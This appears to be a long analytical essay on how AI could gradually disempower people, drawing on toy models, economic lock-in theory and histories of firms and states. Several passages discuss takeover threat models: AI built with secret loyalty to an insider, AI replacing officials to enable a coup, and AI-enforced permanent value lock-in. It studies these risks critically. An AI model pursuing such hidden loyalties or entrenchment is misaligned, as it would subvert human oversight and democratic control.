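
Delegation can spread without concentrating power. If every insurer let software settle its claims, there might still be thousands of insurers, none of them dominant.

Remedies for concentration can even speed up delegation to machines. When rivals copy a leading firm, they prevent it from pulling away, but if its lead came from delegating to machines, copying it makes everyone delegate sooner. Competition between AI developers raises a similar problem. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model in which firms see enormous value in being the first to develop human-level AI, although an unsafe system might cause a catastrophe. When competition in the model is intense, the entry of more firms can make the race riskier. Breaking up a leading developer might therefore reduce its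 political influence but encourage its successors to cut corners on safety.

But a monopoly isn't clearly safer. A single developer has more time for testing, but outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it used that time well, and every system would share any hidden flaw in its model. Its leaders would also be better placed than anyone else to seize power.

### How slow accumulation could prepare a coup

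Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine that possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Very capable AI could replace many of the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help with a coup, and the three researchers see three main sources of danger:

- **Loyalty to a leader:** a head of state or a company's chief executive could put AI systems in place of staff and have them obey him personally instead of the law.
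- **Secret loyalty:** someone with access to an AI system's development could make it serve them while it appeared to serve its users. If AI later built its own successors, the loyalty might pass to them.
- **Exclusive access:** a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for strategy, persuasion, cyber operations or weapons development before anyone else had a comparable system.

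They argue that such a coup could succeed even in an established democracy, though they assume AI far more capable than the systems available when they wrote. They describe what AI would make possible and give no direct evidence that anyone is planning a coup. Leaders who wanted to try would also have to hide their intentions from colleagues and from engineers who could inspect the systems.

Years of gradual change could make such a coup easier. Suppose a country's tax office, police and army each buy AI from the same company because it offers the best product at the lowest price. Whoever controls the company's software updates might then need the cooperation of only a handful of people to control all three, when twenty years earlier it would have taken thousands. No official had to make a reckless decision, and each could show that the contract saved money.

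Gradually accumulating resources also gives a group more reason to use force. A group whose share has grown from 5% to 40% has more to lose from a new tax or an antitrust case than it did at the start, and is better able to prevent either one by force. Its opponents know this and might act first while they still can, as the governments do in "The Second Renaissance".

However, economic power does not automatically bring political power. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man when the authorities arrested him in 2003, and a state company later took over most of his oil business. An AI company's data centres are on some government's territory and depend on its power grid, and a government with loyal police can send them in. This defence is weaker if the police depend on the company's systems. A head of state already commands the police and the army, so governments that buy AI may be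 a greater danger than the companies that sell it.

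## How losses in one part of society spread to the others

When the Russian authorities arrested Khodorkovsky, the state overruled one of the most powerful men in the economy. Democracies use the same power more gently when they regulate a bank or break up a monopoly. So if AI weakened people's position in the economy, they might still protect themselves through the state, or through a culture that would not tolerate their exclusion. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work for long. They make three claims about how the economy, the state and culture affect one another:

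1. Each system influences the others, and that influence can serve any end.
2. Using one system to correct another shifts the burden onto the system that does the correcting.
3. The same incentives to rely less on people act on all three.

Influence between parts of society can serve any end, so its existence alone is no reason to expect a bad outcome. A government can tax AI companies to support the workers they displaced, or it can send police to break up the workers' protests. Companies can use what they save through automation to lobby for more of it. Many countries start with institutions that serve people fairly well, and the same kind of influence could keep them that way, since voters with secure jobs and reliable news can elect governments that protect both. The economists Bisin and Verdier (2024), in *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, find that culture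 and institutions strengthen each other's effects under some conditions and dampen them under others.

Shared incentives matter because a backup is of little use if it fails for the same reason as the system it backs up. If each of the three systems had a 10% chance of failing people and the failures were independent, all three would fail together in one case in a thousand. If a single cause produced every failure, the chance could be as high as 10%. The incentives are probably stronger in some systems than in others. A firm that keeps expensive staff may lose business to cheaper competitors and go bankrupt, but a parliament that keeps its members faces no such competition.

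### How income support shifts the burden

*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a 2025 essay by Kulveit, describes a pattern in his conversations about these risks. When he points out that automation could reduce people's economic power, people reply that the state will redistribute income. When he explains why states might care less about their citizens, they look to culture and democratic institutions. When he turns to culture, they suggest an economic or political remedy. He thinks each reply is reasonable but that together they are circular. The essay is a subjective account, and the people he talked to may have believed that one strong system would be enough to repair the others.

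Government spending cuts hurt households more when they depend on public income support. Suppose a household earns $40,000 in wages and receives $4,000 from the government. A 10% cut in government payments costs it $400, less than 1% of its income. If AI then takes over the jobs and the government replaces the wages in full, the household still has $44,000, but the same 10% cut would cost it $4,400, a tenth of its income. Nobody in the household could work longer hours to make up the difference or use wages to rebuild lost savings.

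The government now has to collect enough money from AI companies, resist their lobbying and keep paying people whose work and taxes it no longer needs. Voters can punish it if it fails, but they have to judge whether a cut in these payments is necessary or merely convenient, and they might get much of their information from AI systems owned by the companies paying the tax. People who can no longer rely on the economy for their income then rely on the state, and they rely on culture to hold the state to account.

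*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* suggests that the correction could also fail because governments respond to visible emergencies. They would pay for relief when an industry collapsed but neglect the slow decline in people's economic role. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI systems process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reason to look after citizens. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Oman's steep fall in child mortality. Its advice about timing may still be sound, although a later government could repeal the tax.

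Dependence on the state can make people more politically active. The political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the American public pension, helped make older people unusually active in politics. Poorer pensioners, who rely on it most, were especially likely to take political action over it. An income for everyone might have the same effect, and it would give people more time to organise. In that case, an economic loss would strengthen people politically, the opposite of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

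### Three linked systems in a simple model

A small model can show how much depends on the strength of these links. It is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. Let x be the loss of human influence in one system, where 0 means that people have as much influence as today and 1 means that they have none. Three things change x:

- AI and competition add a constant amount, b, each year.
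- People win back a fraction, r, of what they have lost each year, for example by voting or suing.
- Each of the other two systems adds c times its own loss each year.

If all three systems are alike and start from the same point, the loss in each of them changes at the rate

dx/dt = b + 2cx − rx = b + (2c − r)x

Suppose b is 0.01 and r is 0.10, so each year people lose one percentage point of influence and win back a tenth of the accumulated loss. Without links between the systems, the loss levels off at 0.10, where people win back as much as they lose. Links slow the net recovery, so the loss settles at a higher level, b / (r − 2c), provided r is larger than 2c.

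| Years | No links (c = 0) | Weaker links (c = 0.04) | Stronger links (c = 0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Level where the loss settles | 0.10 | 0.50 | None |

People resist equally hard in every column, and each system would be stable on its own. With the stronger links, the other two systems together add more loss than people can win back, and the loss is complete after about 55 years. The change comes at c = 0.05, where the added loss equals what people can win back. Systems that are stable alone can therefore be unstable together, so someone who studied the economy, the state and culture separately could correctly find each of them safe but wrongly conclude that the whole is safe.

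After a decade, the two linked cases differ by only two percentage points, a gap too small for any existing measure of human influence to detect. The time people take to recover from a small setback might be a better early warning. If a crisis reduced human influence by an extra 0.01 in every system, half of that extra loss would disappear in seven years without links. At c = 0.04 this would take about 35 years, and at c = 0.06 the extra loss would instead double about every 35 years.

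Small errors in estimating recovery matter just as much. At c = 0.04, the loss settles at 0.33 if r is 0.11, 0.50 if r is 0.10 and 1.00 if r is 0.09. Nobody has measured r or c for any society, and researchers have yet to agree on how to measure x. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even within the narrower field of military AI. The paper expresses hope that long-running studies could eventually detect the process before its worst effects.

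The links could also help people. If a loss in one system provoked a response in the others, as Social Security did among pensioners, c would be negative. At c = −0.05, the loss settles at 0.05, half what it would be without links.

Ecologists discovered a similar effect of links decades ago. They used to think that an ecosystem with more species and more connections would be more stable, as *Are large complex economic systems unstable?* (2010) recounts, until Robert May showed in 1972 that a large system with random connections is more likely to be unstable. May's condition for stability is

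σ√(SC) < d

where S is the number of parts, C is the share of possible links that exist, σ is the typical strength of a link and d is how strongly each part regulates itself. With 100 parts that all affect one another, d has to be more than 10 times σ. In May's random systems some links reinforce a disturbance and others counter it, so they partly cancel out. If every link were reinforcing and equally strong, self-regulation would have to be more than 99 times as strong as a link. A theory of gradual disempowerment that leaves out countering links therefore makes society look far less stable than one that includes them.

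### What the model leaves out

The three systems are unlikely to affect one another equally. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture comes first because people form their political values there, and that distorted values lead to bad politics, bad politics to bad economic regulation, and bad regulation to faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. It cites the effects of social media on elections and trust as evidence, but researchers still dispute the size of those effects. If each system affected only the next one in this ring, the loss would settle at 0.25 even with the stronger links. If the other two systems never affected culture, losses could spread from it but would always settle, because instability needs a closed loop.

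Systems also respond at different speeds. A fashion can change in weeks, while a constitution may take decades. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) finds that such differences make complex systems with random links more likely to be stable. But if every link is reinforcing, as in the model, slowing one system down as a whole changes how fast the loss grows, not whether it eventually levels off.

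People in the model react to a loss at once, whereas parliaments often pass a law years after the loss that prompted it. Such a delay could change how even a system without links behaves. With r at 0.10, a delay of more than about four years makes the loss overshoot before it settles, and a delay of more than about 16 years produces swings that keep growing.

The model is also linear, so doubling a loss always doubles its effect, and no system within it has a tipping point. *Coupled catastrophes* (Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza, 2014) studies linked systems that do have tipping points. Its equations imply that, with a link of strength 0.1, the second of two systems tips at a pressure of about 0.44 if the first is intact, but at about 0.27 once the first has tipped. An intact system therefore helps its neighbour withstand pressure, and its failure suddenly makes the neighbour's failure more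 likely.

A failure can also skip a system. If the system in the middle is far from its tipping point, it may change only slightly when the first one tips, but that slight change can still tip a fragile third system. Brummitt and colleagues compared this with the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in December 2010. Protests tended to spread locally, but some seemed to skip a country. By analogy, an economic shock might leave a government almost unharmed and still ruin news organisations that were already close to bankruptcy. A stable government would therefore not prove that the damage had stopped.

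### Whether the scenarios leave out resistance

Perhaps the largest omission is that nobody in the model decides anything. People win back the same tenth of their losses every year, whether or not they understand what is happening. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues use only positive feedback, which reinforces the risks, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

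Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to interpret what AI is doing and to organise around their interpretations. A society that expected to lose control might act before it suffered any loss, just as customers in a bank run withdraw their money because they expect the bank to fail. He also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions. In the model's terms, r would change over time and c would differ between countries, so the future would branch instead of following one curve.

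He is right that these accounts emphasize positive feedback, but "only positive feedback" goes too far. Kulveit and colleagues consider that people might use the state and culture to defend their economic power, though they expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken that defence. Kasirzadeh describes a society that can absorb shocks at first but gradually loses that ability, which means its negative feedback weakens over time.

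Another possible reply is that the existence of resistance does little to show whether the process would stop. In the model, people resist from the first year and still lose if the links are strong enough. A critic who claims that the process would stop therefore has to argue about how strong resistance would be, as does anyone who claims that it would continue.

Another reply is that resistance depends on the influence people are losing. Strikes, for example, should work less well as employers need fewer workers. Similarly, Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to hold back a revolt. A small change to the model shows how much this dependence matters. In the table, the recovery rate r either stays at 0.10, falls in proportion to the influence people lose, or rises as they lose more. When people have lost half their influence, r is 0.10, 0.05 or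 0.15 respectively.

| Recovery as people lose influence | Settles at, c = 0 | Settles at, c = 0.04 | Settles at, c = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.10 | 0.50 | Never |
| Weakens | 0.11 | Never | Never |
| Strengthens | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

If resistance weakens, the links that previously led to a loss of half lead to a complete loss in about 52 years. If resistance strengthens, the loss levels off even with the strongest links in the table. Much of the dispute between Jedlička and the researchers he criticises is therefore about which row is closest to reality.

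*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to expect resistance to strengthen. People would have time to study a gradual process as it unfolds, and they could use powerful AI to help them respond. If everyone were heading for absolute disempowerment, they would all have an extremely strong incentive to prevent it. The argument from incentives assumes that people would still have the means to act when the danger became obvious.

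*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people who delegate to AI could lose their skills. It compares them to a bacterium that lives inside a host and has shrunk from about 4,300 genes to 580 because the host supplies what the lost genes once provided. In the model, once AI capability passes about 0.85 on the model's scale, people abruptly become dependent and recover extremely slowly. Occasional AI failures help because they force people to practise. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models how human thinking, data quality and AI capability affect one another. Its simulations produce improvement, a steady balance or decline, depending on which kind of feedback is stronger. Both papers show that a collapse is mathematically possible, but neither measures how strong the feedback is in a real society.

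As people lose influence, their motive to resist could also grow while their means of resisting shrink. People who have lost a fifth of their influence may still be able to strike but see little reason to. By the time they have lost four fifths, they may have strong reasons to strike but no leverage. Recovery would then be strongest somewhere in between, and its success would depend on whether people recognised the problem by that point. A stronger reaction would not always mean a stronger recovery, either. Jedlička thinks that workers and firms whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a powerful bloc and oppose the people AI has displaced.

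## How early choices become hard to reverse

A firm that has built its business around AI has reason to defend the technology, even if it hesitated to adopt it. Its suppliers and trained staff also make adoption easier for the next firm. Since the 1980s, economists have studied this kind of feedback in competitions between technologies. In their models, a choice can become permanent without anyone intending it, which helps explain why people might be unable to reverse early choices about AI.

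### A lead that nobody can overturn

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the best-known model of the process. People choose between two technologies one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer one technology and half the other. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience and its users can share parts and skills. *Path Dependence* points out, for example, that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of the connecting lines use it.

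Suppose firms choose between supervised software, which prepares decisions for staff, and autonomous software, which makes the decisions itself. Cautious firms value supervised software at 10 more than autonomous software, while hasty firms have the opposite preference, equally strong. Each earlier buyer of a product raises its value to the next buyer by 0.5. If autonomous software is ahead by n buyers, a cautious firm that chooses it gains 0.5 × n from joining the majority but gives up the 10 from its own preference. The gain and the loss are equal at a lead of 10 / 0.5 = 20 buyers.

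Until one product leads by 21, each firm follows its own taste, so the lead rises or falls by one with each purchase, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. If autonomous software gets 21 ahead, cautious firms start to buy it too, and every later purchase adds to its lead. Supervised software would take over the market in the same way. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the chances follow from a classic problem called the gambler's ruin. From an even start, each product has a 50% chance of winning, and it takes 441 purchases on average before one wins. A lead of ten raises the leader's chance to about 74%. Whichever product wins, half the firms would have preferred the other if both had been equally popular.

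A government that wanted to keep supervised software in use would need to act early. Winning back the cautious firms takes a subsidy of just over 0.5 per purchase when autonomous software is 21 ahead, more than 40 when it is 100 ahead, and more than 490 when it is 1,000 ahead. Arthur (1983) warns in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, that a small subsidy may achieve nothing, while a large one may drive out the leading technology and leave the market just as one-sided as before.

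The market can settle on the worse product even without chance. Suppose all firms agree that autonomous software is worth 10 at the start and gains 0.1 with each buyer, while supervised software is worth 5 and gains 0.5. The first firm buys autonomous software because it is worth more at the time, and every later firm does the same for the same reason. After 100 purchases autonomous software is worth 20, but supervised software would have been worth 55 if the firms had bought it instead.

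These results depend on benefits that keep growing. If each product stopped improving after 15 buyers, popularity could add at most 7.5 to its value, which is less than the preference of 10, so both products would survive. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive once the best dam sites are gone. Firms in the model also cannot wait, switch later, or buy from a company that sells at a loss to build a customer base, as firms in real markets can.

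### The dispute over inferior technologies

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of a bad choice that lasted. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the type bars of his early typewriter from jamming. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were still stuck with this layout long after jamming had stopped being a problem, although August Dvorak had invented a faster one in 1932. Few typists learned Dvorak's layout because few offices had machines that used it, and the shortage of trained typists kept most offices from buying them.

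Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reject both the example and the general conclusion that people drew from it. In an article of 1990 they had already argued that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came from poorly controlled tests, and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in one of them. A test for the US government in 1956 found that typists gained more from extra practice on QWERTY than from retraining. In the later article, they distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

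- **First degree:** an early choice lasts but does no harm. If everyone drives on the left because the first drivers did, nobody is worse off.
- **Second degree:** people come to regret a choice, but they could not have known better when they made it.
- **Third degree:** people knew of a better option that they could feasibly have reached, or know of one now, but did not take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis count only third-degree path dependence as a market failure, and they find it very hard to establish in real cases. People who lose from a bad standard have a reason to organise a switch, and if switching costs more than it gains, keeping the standard is sensible. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, applies the same test to a later defence of David's account and concludes that it fails.

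David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that his critics' reasoning was circular. One of them had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not adopted a better keyboard, if a better one existed. The question assumes that markets correct their own failures, which is what the two sides disagree about. David also asked why the burden of proof should fall on those who doubt that a market has chosen well, when nobody has shown that it did. But he conceded that keyboards and railway gauges are unusually stable, and that in reality disruptions are more frequent.

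Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on the QWERTY keyboard, but their definition of failure is too narrow for judging a loss of human control. Suppose societies hand decisions to AI in good faith and discover 30 years later that they cannot take them back. If nobody could have foreseen this, it would be second-degree path dependence, which economists do not count as inefficient, but it could still be a takeover. Liebowitz and Margolis also rely on people organising a switch as the remedy, and those who regretted the handover might lack the money or authority to do that.

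### Why politics is more prone to lock-in

*Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (Pierson, 2000) extended the economic argument to politics, where Pierson thinks some courses of action can become almost impossible to reverse. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) lists four reasons he gives for this. Political action is collective, so a person who supports a reform achieves little unless many others do the same. Laws and agencies are numerous and build on one another, and people cannot opt out of them as they can stop buying a product. Those in office can use their authority to gain more power, for example by redrawing voting districts. Politics is also more opaque than a market, since a voter can seldom tell which of 50 policies caused a recession.

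A welfare ministry that let AI decide claims could find that choice hard to reverse. A claimant who objected could not change the system alone. Courts would adapt their procedures to the system's records, and other ministries would connect their databases to it. The supplier could lobby for more contracts. If claimants did badly, it would be hard to tell whether the software, the rules or the budget was at fault, especially if AI also chose which reforms the minister saw.

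People also invest in the skills that the current arrangement rewards. The economist Douglass North, quoted by the Sunlight Foundation, observed that where institutions reward piracy, people will work at becoming good pirates. In the welfare ministry, ambitious officials would learn to manage the software rather than judge claims, and would later have little reason to support a return to human decisions.

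The same feedback can protect people. Social Security, for example, created a group of voters who defend it. A law reserving certain decisions for humans could likewise create professions, courts and habits that depend on it. If politics is path dependent, early rules matter a great deal, but that does not by itself favour machines.

### Beliefs that AI repeats back to people

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a chatbot that learns from its users while advising them. The users all try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each takes a new, imprecise measurement in every round. The AI pools everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. They mistakenly treat the report as independent evidence, although it includes what they told the AI earlier, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The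 AI learns this overconfidence from them and passes it back in the next round.

Whether the loop does lasting damage depends on trust. Let N be the number of participants, including the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own belief. The group locks in a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

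With one AI and 100 people, N is 101. If λ₁ is 0.10 and λ₂ is 0.09, the left side is 0.9. Each time old evidence passes from the people to the AI and back, it keeps 90% of its weight, so early mistakes fade and the group converges on the truth. If λ₂ rises to 0.11, the left side is 1.1 and old evidence gains 10% in weight on every round trip. After 50 round trips, it has more than 100 times its original weight, and new measurements can hardly shift the group's opinion.

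A slight rise in trust can therefore change the outcome completely. However, "false" means only that the group never reaches the exact value. People who start with many independent measurements might settle very close to it, but they would end up further away if their early measurements shared a bias. Qiu and colleagues also note that a large N does not guarantee lock-in, because people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. For example, a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. Fact-checking, and AI systems that learn from sources other than their users, can also weaken the loop.

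To test whether the loop works in ordinary language, the researchers had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, simulate 100 people and the expert they consulted. The starting opinions came from a debating forum on Reddit and covered four topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The researchers rated each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the simulated people converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. But 100 copies of one model may agree more readily than 100 real people, and the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the expert.

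Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts if the new version has learned from more recent users. The researchers then followed the most active users individually. Variety was lower after updates on all six of their measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

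The researchers call this early-stage evidence. Less variety also doesn't necessarily mean more error, because users might have learned which questions the chatbot answers well, or a group might have given up a few mistaken ideas.

### Skills that people stop practising

People who wanted to take decisions back would also need the skill to make them. *The enrichment paradox* models how that skill could disappear. H is human skill, D is the share of work that people delegate and K is the capability of AI, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the rate

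dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term in the equation is learning, which happens at rate α. People learn by doing the work they have not delegated, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε lets them learn a little even with no skill. The second term is forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with delegation. In a companion equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate too. Better AI therefore leads people to practice less, which lowers their skill, widens the gap between them and AI, and leads them to delegate more.

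In simulations of 100 people, the result is a steep drop within a narrow range of AI capability.

| AI capability (K) | Human skill that remains |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | More than 80% |
| 0.85 | 59% |
| 0.90 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 5% |

People might use the time they save to become better at something else. When the model is extended to include two skills, total skill rises slightly as long as AI can do only one of the two jobs, but people lose both skills once AI can do both.

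There is evidence that people forget skills when they rely on AI. In one experiment that *The enrichment paradox* cites, students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions did 17% worse than others in an exam without it. In another study, doctors who had worked with AI assistance for 12 weeks had a 21% lower detection rate for precancerous growths in the bowel once they worked without it. The paper uses one such result in each of four fields to set the speed of forgetting in its model, so the model was bound to match those results. When fitted to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries, the model also matched them closely, but the technology in that test was the internet, not AI.

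None of these data test the sudden collapse, and the researchers call the threshold a hypothesis. They estimate K by comparing AI with human experts on four professional tests, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and a model from April 2025 at 0.96. They accept that such tests can overstate what AI can do at work. If the estimates were right, the models available by 2025 would be well past the threshold, and studies that follow the same professionals for years should find large losses.

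The paper's claims about recovery are less secure. It warns that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but its simulations give recovery times of 28 to 78 time units, which would amount to centuries only if each unit lasted several years. Under the paper's equation, people who stopped delegating would relearn slowly at first and then faster, because existing skill makes it easier to gain more. The main obstacle to recovery could be competition from firms that kept delegating.

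### When delegation spreads even as results get worse

In Arthur's model, the winning technology keeps improving. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts his equation to a case where it gets worse. The value to one person of delegating to AI without checking the results is

U = P(n) / C + r × n

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort that delegation takes, and r is the benefit a person gets from each other person who makes the same choice. Hila expects quality to fall once delegation is common, because errors spread and fewer people can spot them.

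Suppose C is 1, r is 0.05, and quality starts at 10 and falls by 0.03 with each user. With 100 users, quality has dropped to 7, but the value of delegating has risen from 10 to 12. Everyone gets worse results than the first user did, yet each person has more reason to delegate. For instance, editors might all accept unchecked AI summaries to keep up with the rest of their industry.

Hila presents no data, and the equation omits the value of checking results, so it cannot be used to determine when people would start checking again. Like Arthur's model and *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, it shows that lock-in is possible under certain assumptions. Hila also describes how lock-in could end. Undetected errors could accumulate until the arrangement becomes unstable, a stubborn minority could keep checking, or institutions could demand proof of where information came from. Data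 support the models of belief and skill, but only for early stages, such as narrower conversations and weaker exam results. No study has yet followed people past one of the proposed thresholds to see whether they can return.

### Permanence over centuries

Rulers who wanted to fix their values forever have always faced several obstacles: they die, their heirs want something else, officials reinterpret their orders, and rivals invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could overcome all of these obstacles.

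The argument starts with the preservation of information. A digital record of a goal can last indefinitely if someone keeps several copies, compares them regularly and repairs any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of damage in any year, a majority of five copies would suffer damage in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With eleven copies, this would happen about once in two billion years.

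Later readers can give a written goal a new meaning, as judges sometimes do with constitutions. To prevent this, an institution could store a mind that understands the goal, such as an AI system or a digital copy of a human brain, and consult it when new questions arise. AI systems with the same goal could serve as the institution's officials, police and soldiers. Other AI systems could compare them with the stored original and replace any that had changed. Finnveden and his colleagues think that if such an institution had no serious rivals and kept its computers in enough places to survive disasters, it could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

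They argue that this would be feasible, not that it will happen. Someone would first have to work out how to give AI a goal reliably. A group would also have to become powerful enough to impose its goal on the world, and want to make it permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse list value lock-in among the challenges of very rapid AI progress, because people in power at the time could entrench themselves with AI that never ages or changes sides. They also suggest that if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, the first to settle them might keep them indefinitely.

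One objection is that spare copies protect against random damage but not against a mistake that all the copies share. If the founders described their goal badly, or the stored mind had a hidden flaw, every copy would give the same wrong answer. The institution might then fail, or it might preserve something nobody had wanted.

Internal conflict could also undo the plan. Before they finished, the founders might quarrel over whose values to preserve. AI systems that share a goal can still disagree about how to achieve it. They could refer such disputes to the stored mind, but after thousands of years of change, it might know little about the world. Updating the mind would risk changing the goal.

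Outside shocks could also bring an institution down, and even small risks add up over long periods. An institution with a 0.1% chance of collapse each year has an 82% chance of lasting 200 years and a 37% chance of lasting 1,000, but almost no chance of lasting 10,000. To have an even chance of surviving a million years, it would need to keep its average annual risk below about one in 1.4 million. A dominant world power would at least face no foreign armies, which have ended many earlier regimes.

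A takeover that lasted only two centuries, or about eight generations, would still be irreversible for the people who lived under it. The argument that one could last a million years applies only if someone, human or machine, has a goal to preserve. If nobody is in control, the arrangement might change or break down sooner.

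## How firms, states and ecosystems have changed in practice

Companies and states have nearly always had someone in charge who wanted them to last, but most have ended. Their history, and that of democracies, lakes and new technologies, is a useful check on the scenarios because it records feedback that really happened. But none of these systems contained machines that could replace people in nearly every role, so each comparison with AI holds only in part.

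### Companies

In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped. Half of a typical group of companies disappeared within about ten years. The risk hardly depended on age, so a company listed for 30 years was about as likely to disappear in the following year as one listed for ten. The exception was the first few years, when fewer companies died than a constant risk would predict, perhaps because they had just raised money from investors.

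British companies seem to have disappeared at a similar rate. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021), only 19 of 1,513 survived the 70 years after 1948. If the risk of disappearing was constant, their half-life was about 11 years.

At this rate, few companies last long enough to accumulate power slowly. In the slower of the earlier growth examples, a group took 45 years to reach half of all resources. A company with a half-life of ten years has about a 4% chance of lasting that long. The most powerful companies probably have better odds. Daepp and colleagues found that companies that were larger when they entered the data survived longer, and 160 companies reported sales in all 60 years.

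However, bankruptcy and liquidation caused only 8% of the deaths. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45%, and much of the company usually continued inside another one. If the ten insurers in a market merge into one, nine of them die and the remaining one controls the whole market. Companies can therefore die at a high rate while concentration grows. Because the risk is nearly constant, a company's age also doesn't indicate whether it will die soon.

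The evidence counts against a scenario in which one AI company slowly takes control, but it is much less relevant to one in which nobody is in control. If an insurer that uses software to settle claims goes bankrupt, its customers may move to another insurer that does the same. Turnover among companies could even speed up delegation to AI, because a new company can use AI from the start and has no staff to dismiss.

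### States

States last longer. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues studied premodern states with survival analysis, a method for measuring how the risk of death changes with age. The data covered 324 states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The researchers found similar patterns in Europe, the Americas and China, where few dynasties lasted more than about 300 years.

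The risk may have levelled off because the most fragile states had already ended, even if the survivors kept weakening. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, recounts that an earlier study of 42 empires found a constant risk. The newer result is based on more cases, and Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that a second database showed the same pattern.

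Kemp, who built the main dataset, explains that a state's "end" can mean the collapse of all its institutions, but also a change of dynasty or Rome's move from republic to empire. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, mentions a stricter version of the dataset that counts only losses of independence lasting more than 25 years, and warns that many dates are uncertain. Some endings may have helped ordinary people, since many premodern states were extremely unequal.

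Conquests, coups and droughts often ended states, but the archaeologist Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, told Washington State University that such events are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. This fits Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk. But the survival curves can't show what weakened these states. Environmental damage, growing inequality and extractive institutions are possible causes that the researchers have yet to test.

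The Pueblo societies of what is now the southwestern United States went through crises around the years 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Resilience reports that they took longer to recover from each crisis than from the one before. The slower recovery might have served as a warning, but archaeologists identified it centuries later, and it is unclear whether anyone at the time could have noticed a trend that took so many generations to develop.

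Permanent lock-in would require an institution to last far longer than these lifespans. A state that lasts 200 years on average has roughly a 0.5% chance of ending each year. To have an even chance of surviving a million years, an institution would need an annual risk about 7,000 times lower. Finnveden and his colleagues think AI could remove many of the causes of past endings, but nobody has yet done this for any state.

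### Democracies

A state can survive while losing much of its democracy. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, asks thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of features, such as the freedom of the press and the independence of the courts. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, down from a peak of 50 in 2021. Only 18 were becoming more democratic.

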